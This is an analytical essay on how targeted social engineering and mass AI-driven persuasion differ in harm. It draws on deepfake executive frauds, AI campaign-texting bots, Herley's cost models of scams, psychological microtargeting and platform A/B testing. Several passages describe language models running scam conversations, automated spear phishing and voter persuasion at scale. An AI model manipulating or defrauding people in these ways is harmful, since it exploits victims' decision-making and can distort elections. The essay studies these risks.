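# Targeted social engineering and mass automated persuasion: how their harms differ

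## Two kinds of manipulation and how to count their harm

Manipulation influences people by exploiting or undermining their ability to decide, rather than by giving them good reasons. In targeted manipulation, someone deceives or pressures chosen people and spends effort on each of them. In mass automated persuasion, someone uses software to try to change the beliefs or behaviour of very many people, with little effort per person. Targeted manipulation can ruin its victims but reaches few people, while mass persuasion can reach millions but usually has a small effect on each. Large-scale data and cheap AI cast doubt on the argument that manipulators who have only a weak effect on each person can do only limited harm in total.

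A fraud in Singapore is an example of targeted social engineering. On 24 March 2025 a scammer posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). A supposed lawyer then phoned to stress how important and confidential the project was. On 25 March the director joined a Zoom call with deepfakes (synthetic video imitating real people) of the firm's chief executive and other officials, and he transferred more than US$499,000, as HCAMag reported in *Singapore firm nearly lost $500,000 after deepfake video scam*. He realised it was a fraud only when the callers asked for another US$1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and withheld the money on 28 March.

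In mass automated persuasion, a million voters might each receive a text message tailored to their concerns. American campaigns came fairly close to this in 2026. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that hold thousands of personalised conversations at once in a candidate's voice. A human usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One supplier, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The bots also record what each voter wants, which helps campaigns shape later messages. Most campaigns describe the bots as a way to listen to voters, though CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some use them to persuade.

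### The main terms

A bot that accurately answers a question about a candidate's tax plan can influence a voter without manipulating them, so the terms used here must distinguish honest influence from manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that the person could in theory resist. This includes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Other writers use "persuasion" only for giving reasons, but the wider sense suits mass systems because their output often combines rational persuasion with manipulation. The paper's example of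 this mix is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Social engineering means deceiving a person into handing over money, access or information, as the callers did in Singapore, rather than using a technical attack. A nudge shifts people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any or changing their price much. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate nudges the patient towards the operation. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can write and converse. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision, such as sending messages and deciding what to do with the replies.

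### Whether manipulation must be hidden

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say that manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by finding and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert if its target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. Susser and colleagues reason that people live under countless influences and can mostly notice, weigh and allow for them, but cannot allow for an influence they cannot see.

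The definition distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both work openly. It also separates manipulative nudges from other nudges. A nutrition label is open and helps people think. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias, though Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum allow that the benefit may justify it.

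Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses similar examples to argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one, taken from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and why, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

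Klenk adds a more theoretical objection. If manipulation must succeed in staying hidden, then a salesman who flatters a car buyer has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through the flattery. Whether manipulation took place would depend on the buyer's alertness or luck, and policy would drift towards educating victims instead of restraining manipulators. This objection looks weaker than the examples, because Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can reply that the salesman tried to manipulate and failed, much as a liar whom nobody believes has tried to deceive and failed. They do say that the attempt to stay hidden matters most. But the father in Barnhill's case need not have tried to hide anything, and their suggestion that such people are usually failed concealers does not fit him well.

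Klenk defines manipulation by a kind of disregard rather than by hiddenness. On his account, a person acts manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals to that person any reasons for it. He first called this careless influence, but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully. The account extends easily to automated systems. People running a campaign would meet the definition if they let software pick whichever message draws the most replies and did not care whether the message gave anyone a reason, even if they disclosed all of this.

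The dispute is still open. The encyclopedia's 2026 revision includes Robert Noggle's proposal that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, Shlomo Cohen's denial that any strict definition can succeed, and Cass Sunstein's suggestion that an approximate one is enough for the law. The dispute affects what disclosure laws can achieve. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message if the voter is talking to a virtual assistant. On the hidden-influence view, disclosure can in principle remove the manipulation, although Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that people would also need to know who is steering them, how and why. On Klenk's view, manipulation might remain even after full disclosure. Since open pressure can do real damage, this section's definition of manipulation does not require secrecy.

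### How many actors, how capable, and how many people they reach

The number of manipulators, the ability of each and the number of people each one reaches can vary separately. Claims that skilled manipulators are too rare to do much harm overall tend to conflate the three. In Cardiff University's essay series *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), Klenk imagines a psychopath who terrorises his companions in a remote village, and then the same man with thousands of followers on social media. His ability is the same in both cases. Ability is also unevenly spread. A few data-rich firms hold specific insights into people's behaviour, while anyone can learn general tricks, such as the shrewd use of default options, from popular books.

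A few capable people may work by hand, giving close attention to a single target, as in the fraud against Fideuram, an Italian private bank. In February 2026 its chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, and then a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. He ordered transfers that cost the bank €95 million, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

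A few actors can still have many targets, however. In November 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over a similar scheme, in which fraudsters posing as executives and lawyers allegedly took $129 million (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). The indictment alleges that the three and their co-conspirators targeted thousands of companies (Brinsa, 2026, *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

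A few people may also control a mass system, so it is more useful to count controllers than accounts or agents. A controller is the person or organisation that decides what a persuasion system pushes people towards. Ten thousand bots texting on behalf of one candidate count as one actor, because counting them separately would make influence look far more scattered than it is.

### Counting the harm

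A simple sum puts the two kinds of manipulation on the same footing:

harm = (people reached × share who succumb × average loss per person) + collective harm

The part in brackets covers harm to individuals, which may be concentrated, with large losses for a few people, or dispersed, with small losses for many. Collective harm is harm to a shared good, such as a fair election or public trust, that would not appear in a list of individual losses. The table gives three worked examples with invented numbers.

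| Invented case | People reached | Share who succumb | People affected | Loss per person | Money lost | Possible collective harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud on executives | 20 | 10% | 2 | $1 million | $2 million | Little |
| Mass fraud | 10 million | 0.01% | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2 million | Some loss of trust |
| Election messages | 4 million | 0.5% | 20,000 | None | None | A different government |

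The two frauds cost the same in total, although the mass fraud succeeds a thousand times less often per person. Victims would experience them differently, because the targeted fraud takes $1 million from each of two people, while the mass fraud takes $2,000 from each of a thousand, and for some of them that may be all their savings. The total doesn't show this difference, so it should be reported with the number of victims and the size of each loss.

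In the election case, if all 20,000 voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 40,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. With 4 million people voting, that is one percentage point. It would defeat a candidate who was going to win by 30,000 votes, but not one who was going to win by 300,000. Collective harm of this kind can therefore jump from almost nothing to a great deal at a threshold, whereas money losses from fraud rise steadily with the number of victims. If the messages gave voters accurate and relevant reasons to switch, the changed votes are ordinary politics and should not be counted as harm from manipulation.

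Real figures need care before they go into the sum. Vector Political's figures work out to about one conversation for every hundred messages sent, so its reach is about a hundred times larger if every delivered text counts than if only conversations do. Losses can be counted before or after money is recovered. Fideuram initially lost €95 million, but the authorities recovered more than half, and about €36 million was still missing in September 2026. In Singapore, the police stopped nearly the whole loss. The money belonged to the company in both cases, but the person the fraudsters deceived may have been harmed in other ways. Fideuram's chairman resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

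Some harm can't be measured in money. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the outcome of persuasion, such as lost money, from harm in the process itself. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat harm in the process as primary. They argue that people manipulated into eating better, even by someone who means well, have lost something because they no longer understand why they act as they do. They also see a collective harm, since democratic institutions are supposed to reflect decisions that people have made for themselves. On this view, adding up financial losses undercounts the harm of mass manipulation, which may wrong a great many people without costing them any money.

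### The bounded-reach argument

The claim that weak manipulators can do only limited harm, the bounded-reach argument, rests on four premises:

1. Effort per target is costly, so a manipulator with little time or money can work on only a few people.
2. A weak actor cannot tell who is susceptible, or what would work on them.
3. Effects per person are small.
4. Rival influences offset one another.

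These premises imply that the total harm stays small. Manipulation takes effort, which limits how many people a manipulator reaches. Manipulators know little about their targets, which limits the share who succumb, and the small effects of manipulation limit that share or the loss per person. Opposing campaigns can also offset each other, which matters mainly for collective harm. If two campaigns push the same voters in opposite directions with equal force, the election result may not change.

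The premises also matter more in some cases than in others. Small effects per person limit the total harm only when reach is limited too. In the hypothetical mass fraud, a success rate of one in ten thousand still brings in $2 million when ten million people receive the message. The equivalent worry for elections is what Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation, influence that is unlikely to change any one person but predictably changes a group. Offsetting gives no protection against theft, because a second fraudster's thefts add to the losses from the first.

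All four are empirical claims, and cheap AI or large-scale data could undermine one without affecting the others. The sections below test them in turn, starting with the one about effort.

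## Why a manipulator working by hand reaches few people

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet. Many neglected basic security precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any one year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that the reason was economic, since attacks that take effort on each person cost too much to use on most people. His later papers express the cost of that effort in formulas, which also show what happens when the effort becomes cheap.

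### The profit condition and the two cost curves

A criminal who works for money must on average take more than he spends. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average includes failed attacks, so a fraud that takes $400 from one person in 20 gains only $20 per attempt. The cost includes the search for suitable victims and the work of turning stolen access into spendable money. It is tempting to treat the costs of online crime as practically zero. Herley answers that criminals would then attack everyone all the time, and the puzzle would be why there is so little spam.

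Reach depends on how the total cost grows with the number of people attacked. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when doubling the number of targets adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Phishing, which uses fraudulent messages that seem to come from a trusted sender, is the standard example. Once the equipment is in place, ten million emails cost hardly more than five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) explained in a report on a talk by Herley. In a non-scalable attack, the cost is proportional to the number of targets:

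C(N) ∝ N

If a scammer puts $20 worth of labour into each person, a hundred people cost $2,000 and a million cost $20 million.

Herley classed labour-intensive social engineering and spear phishing as non-scalable because someone has to spend time on every target. In spear phishing, the attacker researches the recipient and tailors the email to them. This may succeed far more often than an email addressed to "Dear Paypal customer", but the attacker has to repeat the research for each new recipient. Some frauds are scalable only at first. The "Nigerian" fraud, which promises a fortune to people who first pay some fees, starts with a mass email that costs almost nothing per recipient, then turns into a long correspondence with each person who answers.

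A trick that works on one person can lose money when used on many. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. A dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

An attacker who spends effort on each person reaches far fewer people, so he has to make far more from each victim. In his 2010 paper, Herley concluded that such an attacker needs targets whose wealth is concentrated in few hands and visible from outside. The chairman of Fideuram fits this description because his position was public and he could order very large transfers. Most people do not, so a fraudster working by hand does best to ignore them.

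### Finding the people worth attacking

A viable target would both fall for the attack and yield more than it costs, so wealth alone does not make someone a good target. An attacker cannot see directly who is viable and has only signs to go on, such as a person's address, job or employer. Herley worked out how informative those signs have to be.

Let d be the share of the population that is viable, and let T be the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to make a profit or stay within his budget. When viable people are rare, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives approximately

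P(viable | signs) ≈ d × P(signs | viable) / P(signs | not viable)

The attacker should approach a person only if this probability is at least T. Rearranging gives the constraint on target selection:

P(signs | viable) / P(signs | not viable) ≥ T / d

The signs must be at least T/d times as common among viable people as among everyone else, where T is the share of attacks that must succeed and d is the share of people who are viable. In Herley's example, T is 1/20 and d is 1/10,000, so the signs must be at least 500 times as common.

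Counting people shows where this number comes from. Among ten million people, 1,000 are viable. Suppose that 100 of those 1,000 show some telling combination of signs. If one approach in 20 must succeed, the attacker can make at most 2,000 approaches to catch these 100, so at most 1,900 of the other 9,999,000 people may show the same signs. The signs then occur in 10% of viable people and about 0.019% of the rest, an exact ratio of 526, compared with 500 from the approximate formula.

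Herley compares this demanding standard with the accuracy of mammograms, which flag about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5. The comparison overstates the fraudster's difficulty, because a screening test has to catch most cancers, whereas a fraudster can settle for the most obvious tenth of his possible victims. But doctors had decades of work and many known cases to learn from, while a criminal finds out who is viable only by attacking people. When viable people are rare, he needs good signs to find enough of them to learn from.

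### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

One solution is to get likely victims to identify themselves. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. Scammers lie about everything else, so they could easily claim to write from Switzerland, yet most name a country that many people associate with exactly this fraud.

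Herley's answer is that the first email is nearly free to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes labour. The worst outcome for the scammer is a person who writes back for weeks, grows suspicious and never pays. A plausible email would draw more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but the time wasted on everyone else would outweigh the extra income. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would later back out. The few who still answer are unusually gullible, which is the trait the scammer most wants to find but cannot observe.

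The explanation fits the emails well, but Herley inferred it from his model and did not compare the profits from plausible and implausible stories. Scammers who copied old scripts that seemed to work would send the same emails without following this reasoning.

### What changes when each approach costs a hundred times less

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that attackers often have to choose between scale and effectiveness. Generic phishing reaches huge numbers of people but rarely succeeds, while spear phishing succeeds more often but takes too much skilled labour to use on a mass scale. The researchers expected AI to ease this trade-off by automating the research and writing. More people would then be able to carry out such attacks, possibly without speaking the target's language, and attackers would have reason to target people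 who had not been worth the effort before.

Five years later, Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied the forecast to Herley's scammers. They argued that such frauds had always been limited by the labour of talking people into paying, not by the number who answer the first email, and that a language model can supply that labour. Later measurements support them on cost and quality. Squire (2026) found in *I Do Intend to Deliver* that a model can conduct a scam conversation for a few cents at most. In the trial described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), automated spear phishing drew as many clicks as human experts' emails.

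Herley's formulas show the effect of a hundredfold fall in cost, and price cuts of this size do happen. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that, when tested on finding sensitive information in emails, a small model was more precise than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, at a hundredth of the price.

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $400 and each approach costs $20. The fraudster breaks even if one approach in 20 succeeds, so T is 1/20. If each approach costs 20 cents instead, he breaks even at one success in 2,000. If one person in 10,000 is viable (d = 1/10,000), the lower cost reduces the required ratio T/d from 500 to 5. Signs as crude as age or neighbourhood might then be informative enough to select targets.

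The number of people worth attacking depends on how well the signs separate viable people from the rest. Herley modelled an attacker who, given a random viable person and a random non-viable one, can tell which is which 95% of the time. This attacker does best by approaching 6.5% of the viable people when the required ratio is about 500, and 68.3% when it is about 5. The table applies these percentages to a population of ten million with 1,000 viable people. Its dollar amounts are invented, but the numbers of people approached follow from Herley's model.

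| | $20 per approach | $0.20 per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Successes needed to break even (T) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Required ratio (T/d) | 500 | 5 |
| Viable people approached | 65 | 683 |
| All people approached | About 700 | About 320,000 |
| Money taken | $26,000 | $273,000 |
| Cost of approaches | $14,000 | $64,000 |
| Profit | $12,000 | $209,000 |

The fraudster approaches more than 400 times as many people but finds only about ten times as many victims. Even if attacks were free, the number of victims could not rise much further, because only 1,000 people in the population are viable. Most of the additional people approached lose only some time and perhaps some trust in strangers' messages. If the cost fell below 4 cents, T would drop below d, and the fraudster would profit from approaching all ten million people without looking for signs. Squire's measurements are in this range,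 although they cover only the conversation and her buyers were also language models.

The calculation keeps d, the share of people who are viable targets, fixed, which probably understates the change. A person who could lose only $10 is not a viable target when an approach costs $20, but becomes one when it costs 20 cents. Persuasion may also improve. Schneier and Raghavan expect a flexible and tireless chatbot to win over many people who would never believe a story about a Nigerian prince. On Herley's curve for the same attacker, with a success worth 20 times the cost of an approach, raising d from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 multiplies the number of victims by 46, because there are more viable targets and the attacker finds a larger share of them.

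When conversation is cheap, scammers also have much less reason to tell an absurd story. A scammer who loses 20 cents on each person who backs out can afford a plausible opening that attracts many doubtful people. Wasting scammers' time becomes a weaker defence too. Herley suggested adding fake targets that look promising but never pay, much as "scam-baiters" already do by hand when they draw fraudsters into pointless correspondence. This hurts a scammer who pays for every hour, but costs an automated one very little.

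Small operators may gain the most from cheaper approaches, because high costs expose them to bad luck. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20. A scammer with $10,000 can afford 500 approaches, and Herley calculates a chance of about 60% that the money runs out before the first success, even if the scheme would be profitable in the long run. At 20 cents per approach, the same budget buys 50,000 attempts and should find about 50 victims. The bounded-reach argument assumes that a manipulator with little money can work on only a few people, which is no longer true where the work is conversation.

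### Cashing out, being noticed and competition

Conversation is only one part of a fraud. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a theft, so thieves who steal bank passwords rely on money mules, who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by a method that banks cannot reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice, so Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

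A fraudster who persuades victims to send the money themselves avoids some of this trouble, but he still has to move the money out of reach before anyone stops it. The finance director in Singapore made the transfer willingly, and the police still withheld nearly all of it. Squire notes that a working version of the marketplace scam in her experiment would also need a real listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. These requirements can limit the size of a fraud however little work the conversations take. If the fraudster in the table can launder only 100 payments, he gains little more from persuading 683 people than from persuading 100.

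Attacks on millions of people are also hard to hide. They alert defenders, who respond, and other criminals, who copy whatever works. AI makes such attacks somewhat easier to hide, because spam filters and similar tools look for repeated patterns, and generated messages can vary far more than messages built from a template, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. Varying the wording does less to hide a burst of new accounts or a stream of payments to the same few recipients.

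Competition lowers a fraudster's return even when nobody intervenes. Several fraudsters may pursue the same viable people, some of whom will already have lost their savings or learned to be suspicious. This leaves fewer viable people, and by Herley's arithmetic, a fall in their density, d, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 divides the number of victims by 46. Rivals can use cheap tools too, so a fraudster's extra profit may not last, but the public still bears the combined losses from all the rivals' thefts.

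Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads relevant to AI, started between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. Criminals had adopted AI mainly in businesses that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, and in some romance scams. The researchers found little evidence that AI had transformed business models or let unskilled newcomers in. They describe cashing out, administration and dealing with customers as important barriers to growth. They conclude that market saturation and the safeguards in commercial models also held criminals back.

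This is good evidence that cheap text did not by itself produce a boom among the small operators who use such forums. It is weaker evidence about fraud as a whole, because the study excludes organised crime groups and states by design, and people with a profitable method have reason not to discuss it in front of competitors. Organised groups may already have solved the problems of moving money and managing staff, in which case cheaper conversation would remove one of their main remaining costs.

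### Attackers with political aims

Herley's profit condition covers crime for money, and only part of it applies to attackers with political aims. Someone who wants to change an election result does not need the campaign to recover its costs. The gain G becomes whatever the controller thinks the result is worth, which may be far more than any fraud could earn, so outsiders cannot show that an attack is unlikely by showing that it would lose money. The controller also does not have to turn a changed vote into money, as a thief must with a stolen password, because the vote is what the controller wanted.

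In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated what propagandists pay for short social media posts. Press reports on Russian operations suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gave an average of about $0.44 per post. A language model could write a post for about one cent. Musser expected most campaigns to have people check the output, which would limit the saving to about 70% even with a very reliable model. That expectation is now dated, because the campaign bots that NPR described answer voters without a person writing each reply. Musser also notes that writing may cost less than maintaining fake accounts and finding ways to distribute the posts.

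Being noticed can harm a political campaign more than it harms a fraudster, who keeps the money from earlier victims even after a platform closes his accounts. A campaign that depends on hiding its source may lose its influence once people learn who is behind it.

The cost of labour was never much of a limit for states. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert campaigns on social media, had about 600 employees and an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014, according to reporting that Musser cites. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect language models to add little to the hacking abilities of states that already have all the resources they need. Cheap AI matters more for groups that could never have hired 600 people. If half of the agency's budget went on wages, that money would have paid for about 11 million posts at Musser's average cost. Such a group could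 use a model to write that many for roughly $110,000, though it would still need accounts to post from and an audience.

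## What large-scale data adds to targeting and nudging

A manipulator who can write to millions of people for almost nothing still has to decide whom to write to and what to tell them. The second premise of the bounded-reach argument is that a weak actor knows neither. Large collections of personal data can help a manipulator find the people who can be influenced, fit the message to each of them, and test many versions on live users to keep whichever works best.

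### Finding the people a message can move

Messages achieve nothing with people who already agree or never will, and they can put off the sender's supporters. The table shows an invented electorate of one million people, divided by how each would vote with and without a message from a candidate.

| Group | People | Vote for the candidate without the message | Vote for the candidate with the message |
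|---|---|---|---|
| Already convinced | 400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Out of reach | 480,000 | No | No |
| Can be won over | 80,000 | No | Yes |
| React badly | 40,000 | Yes | No |

If the campaign writes to everyone, it wins 80,000 votes and loses 40,000, a net gain of 40,000. If it could write only to the people it can win over, it would double that gain with 8% of the messages.

Nobody can see directly which group a person belongs to, because the same person cannot both receive the message and not receive it. Knowing whom someone supports helps little, since the message might win over a lukewarm supporter for good or drive them away. The campaign therefore has to run an experiment. It sends the message to a random half of a test sample, measures support in both halves, and looks for the kinds of people among whom the difference in support is largest. It then sends the message to everyone else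 of those kinds. This takes data on each person's characteristics and a way to observe the result. A shop can record every purchase, but the ballot is secret, so a political campaign usually has to rely on surveys.

Some campaign firms sort voters like this. AggregateIQ placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave and other groups in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership. According to the ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, the firm split voters into categories of persuadability in some of its work. The firm also used personal data from Vote Leave to create "lookalike audiences". An advertiser gives Facebook a list of people, and Facebook shows the advertisement to other users who resemble them. Tools like this weaken the second premise even for small actors, because a client can benefit from a platform's knowledge of its users without seeing it.

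### Fitting the message to the person

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message. If one advertisement works best on everybody, information about individuals adds nothing. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers have disputed whether responses differ enough, although most accept that tailored messages persuade better. The conversation experiments described later address whether AI improves the tailoring.

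The best-known field test targeted people by personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes, the pages and topics they had marked as liked. A database of people who had shared their Likes and taken a 100-item personality test showed which Likes went with which traits. For example, liking the science-fiction series "Stargate" went with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

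In the first campaign, introverted and extraverted women saw advertisements for a beauty retailer, some designed for their own personality and some for the opposite one. The campaign reached 3.13 million people and led to 390 purchases. Matched advertisements produced about 151 purchases per million people reached and mismatched ones about 98, so matching raised purchases by 54% but added only 53 per million. Matching made no difference to clicks.

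The second campaign, for a crossword app, compared people high and low in openness to new experience. Matching the advertisement to people's openness raised installations by 31%, almost entirely because of the people low in openness. Those high in openness were slightly more likely to install the app after seeing the mismatched advertisement, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In the third campaign, a calmer advertisement written for the introverted fans of a puzzle game drew 15% more installations than the company's usual one.

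The main criticism of these experiments is that Facebook, rather than chance, decided who saw each advertisement. As *The A-B Test Deception* explains, a platform's targeting algorithm finds a different mix of users for each advertisement, even when an advertiser believes it is running a randomised comparison. A matched advertisement may then sell more because the platform showed it to likelier buyers. Matz and colleagues found that their first result held after they controlled for age, and their second after they controlled for age and gender, but Facebook can select on much more than age and gender. In the crossword campaign, the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness, while the mismatched one reached only 8,926. That difference doesn't prove that the two groups were different sorts of people, but the study's largest effect comes from this comparison.

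The criticism matters a great deal to a psychologist who wants to know whether personality matching works, but it would matter much less to a manipulator, because extra sales are worth the same whether they come from better wording or a better choice of audience.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, made targeting by personality famous. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, was promoting the company's supposed success in 2016 at getting voters to switch candidates by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told the *Guardian* about the company's methods in 2018. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* says the newspaper reported that the firm and its parent company had taken data from Facebook and built psychological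 profiles of 230 million Americans. The company closed the same year.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) searched Cambridge Analytica's premises and reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. Its account is much less dramatic than the company's own. Cambridge Analytica had bought commercially available data in bulk, by one estimate over 130 billion data points, mostly about American voters. It combined this with Facebook-derived data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had built a personality app. It built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of its staff worried about their leaders' public claims. The ICO also found that the company took no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. Many accounts, including *The persuasive effects of political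 microtargeting*, still link it to Vote Leave.

The penalties concerned how companies handled data and conducted themselves, not any effect on voters. Facebook paid £500,000, and SCL Elections, a company in the same group as Cambridge Analytica, was fined £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice. Nix was banned for seven years from acting as a company director after the ICO referred concerns about the group's conduct to the Insolvency Service. The inquiry did not measure whether the messages changed anyone's vote. It gives good reason to distrust the company's claims of success, but the company could have exaggerated and still had some effect.

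Michal Kosinski, who co-wrote the advertising study, pioneered many of the techniques for inferring personality from Likes but never worked for Cambridge Analytica, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. He thinks the study's results confirm that psychological targeting is effective for digital mass persuasion. The results support this for small purchases, but a vote in a presidential election is probably harder to shift than the choice of a crossword app, because most voters have already heard a great deal about the candidates.

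### Testing versions on live users

A manipulator who has no theory of personality can find effective messages by trial and error, without understanding why they work. A platform can show several versions of a message to randomly chosen users, record how many respond to each, and move more users to the version that does best. It then tries new variations on that version. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes platforms that change users' behaviour with algorithms that run such cycles autonomously and adapt at each step.

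The difficulty is that small differences are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose a share p of people respond to a message, and the tester wants to detect a difference of δ between two versions. The number of people needed for each version is approximately

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

The 16 comes from the usual standards for such tests, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Meeting them requires δ to be about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the chance difference between the two groups. The standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n), so setting δ to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives a coefficient of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

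If 5% of people respond, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point between two versions takes about 7,600 people per version. Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 760,000 per version, because a difference one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many people. The table shows the smallest difference that testers of different sizes could detect, also at a 5% response rate.

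| Tester | People per version | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| A person who contacts 2,000 people | 1,000 | 2.8 pp |
| A scammer who can afford 50,000 approaches | 25,000 | 0.55 pp |
| A firm that sends 2.5 million campaign texts | 1.25 million | 0.08 pp |
| A platform that tests on 100 million users | 50 million | 0.012 pp |

The table understates the scammer's difficulty, because far fewer than 5% of his targets pay. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds, he needs about 24,000 people per script to detect a doubling of his success rate. He could spend his whole budget comparing two scripts and still fail to detect a smaller improvement. Matz and colleagues faced the same problem with rare purchases. At the sales rates they observed, they needed about 700,000 people in each group to detect a 54% rise, by the same formula, and they had more than twice that. To detect a 10% rise,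 they would have needed about 17 million per group.

Small improvements are worth finding because they compound. If each of 50 tests in a row finds a version that does 1% better than the last, the final version does 64% better than the original. With a 5% response rate, each test needs about three million people per version. A lone manipulator can't reach enough people for one such test, while a platform can run all 50 in turn on the same users.

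Some actors can get round this barrier. A campaign texting firm doesn't have a platform's data, but the table shows that it can learn a good deal about which texts draw replies. A rich actor can also pay for its own experiments. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online forum post, calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour to talk to an AI and report their opinions afterwards, but adds that opinions reported straight after a conversation are a poor guide to lasting changes in what people believe and do.

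Advertisers can also let a platform run the tests, but they then learn less than the platform does. Since the algorithm picks a different audience for each advertisement, an advertiser can't tell whether the wording or the audience caused a difference in results. Platforms have little incentive to help advertisers separate the two, according to the summary of Braun and Schwartz (2025) in *A/B Testing Caution*. A weak manipulator can therefore pay to use some of a platform's power to find responsive people, but can't easily take what the platform learns and use it elsewhere.

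### Nudges that update themselves

When a platform combines these uses of data, it creates what Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, calls a hypernudge, a nudge that software continuously updates from personal data. Yeung compares a speed hump, which slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a route to each driver. If the driver ignores the suggestion, Google Maps works out a new one from the car's position and the current traffic. The driver is free to refuse every time, but the software takes each refusal into account in its next suggestion.

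The software in such a system adjusts what a person sees in response to that person's behaviour and to trends across the whole population. The company that designed it also receives the data, and can store it and use it for other purposes. Yeung adds that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

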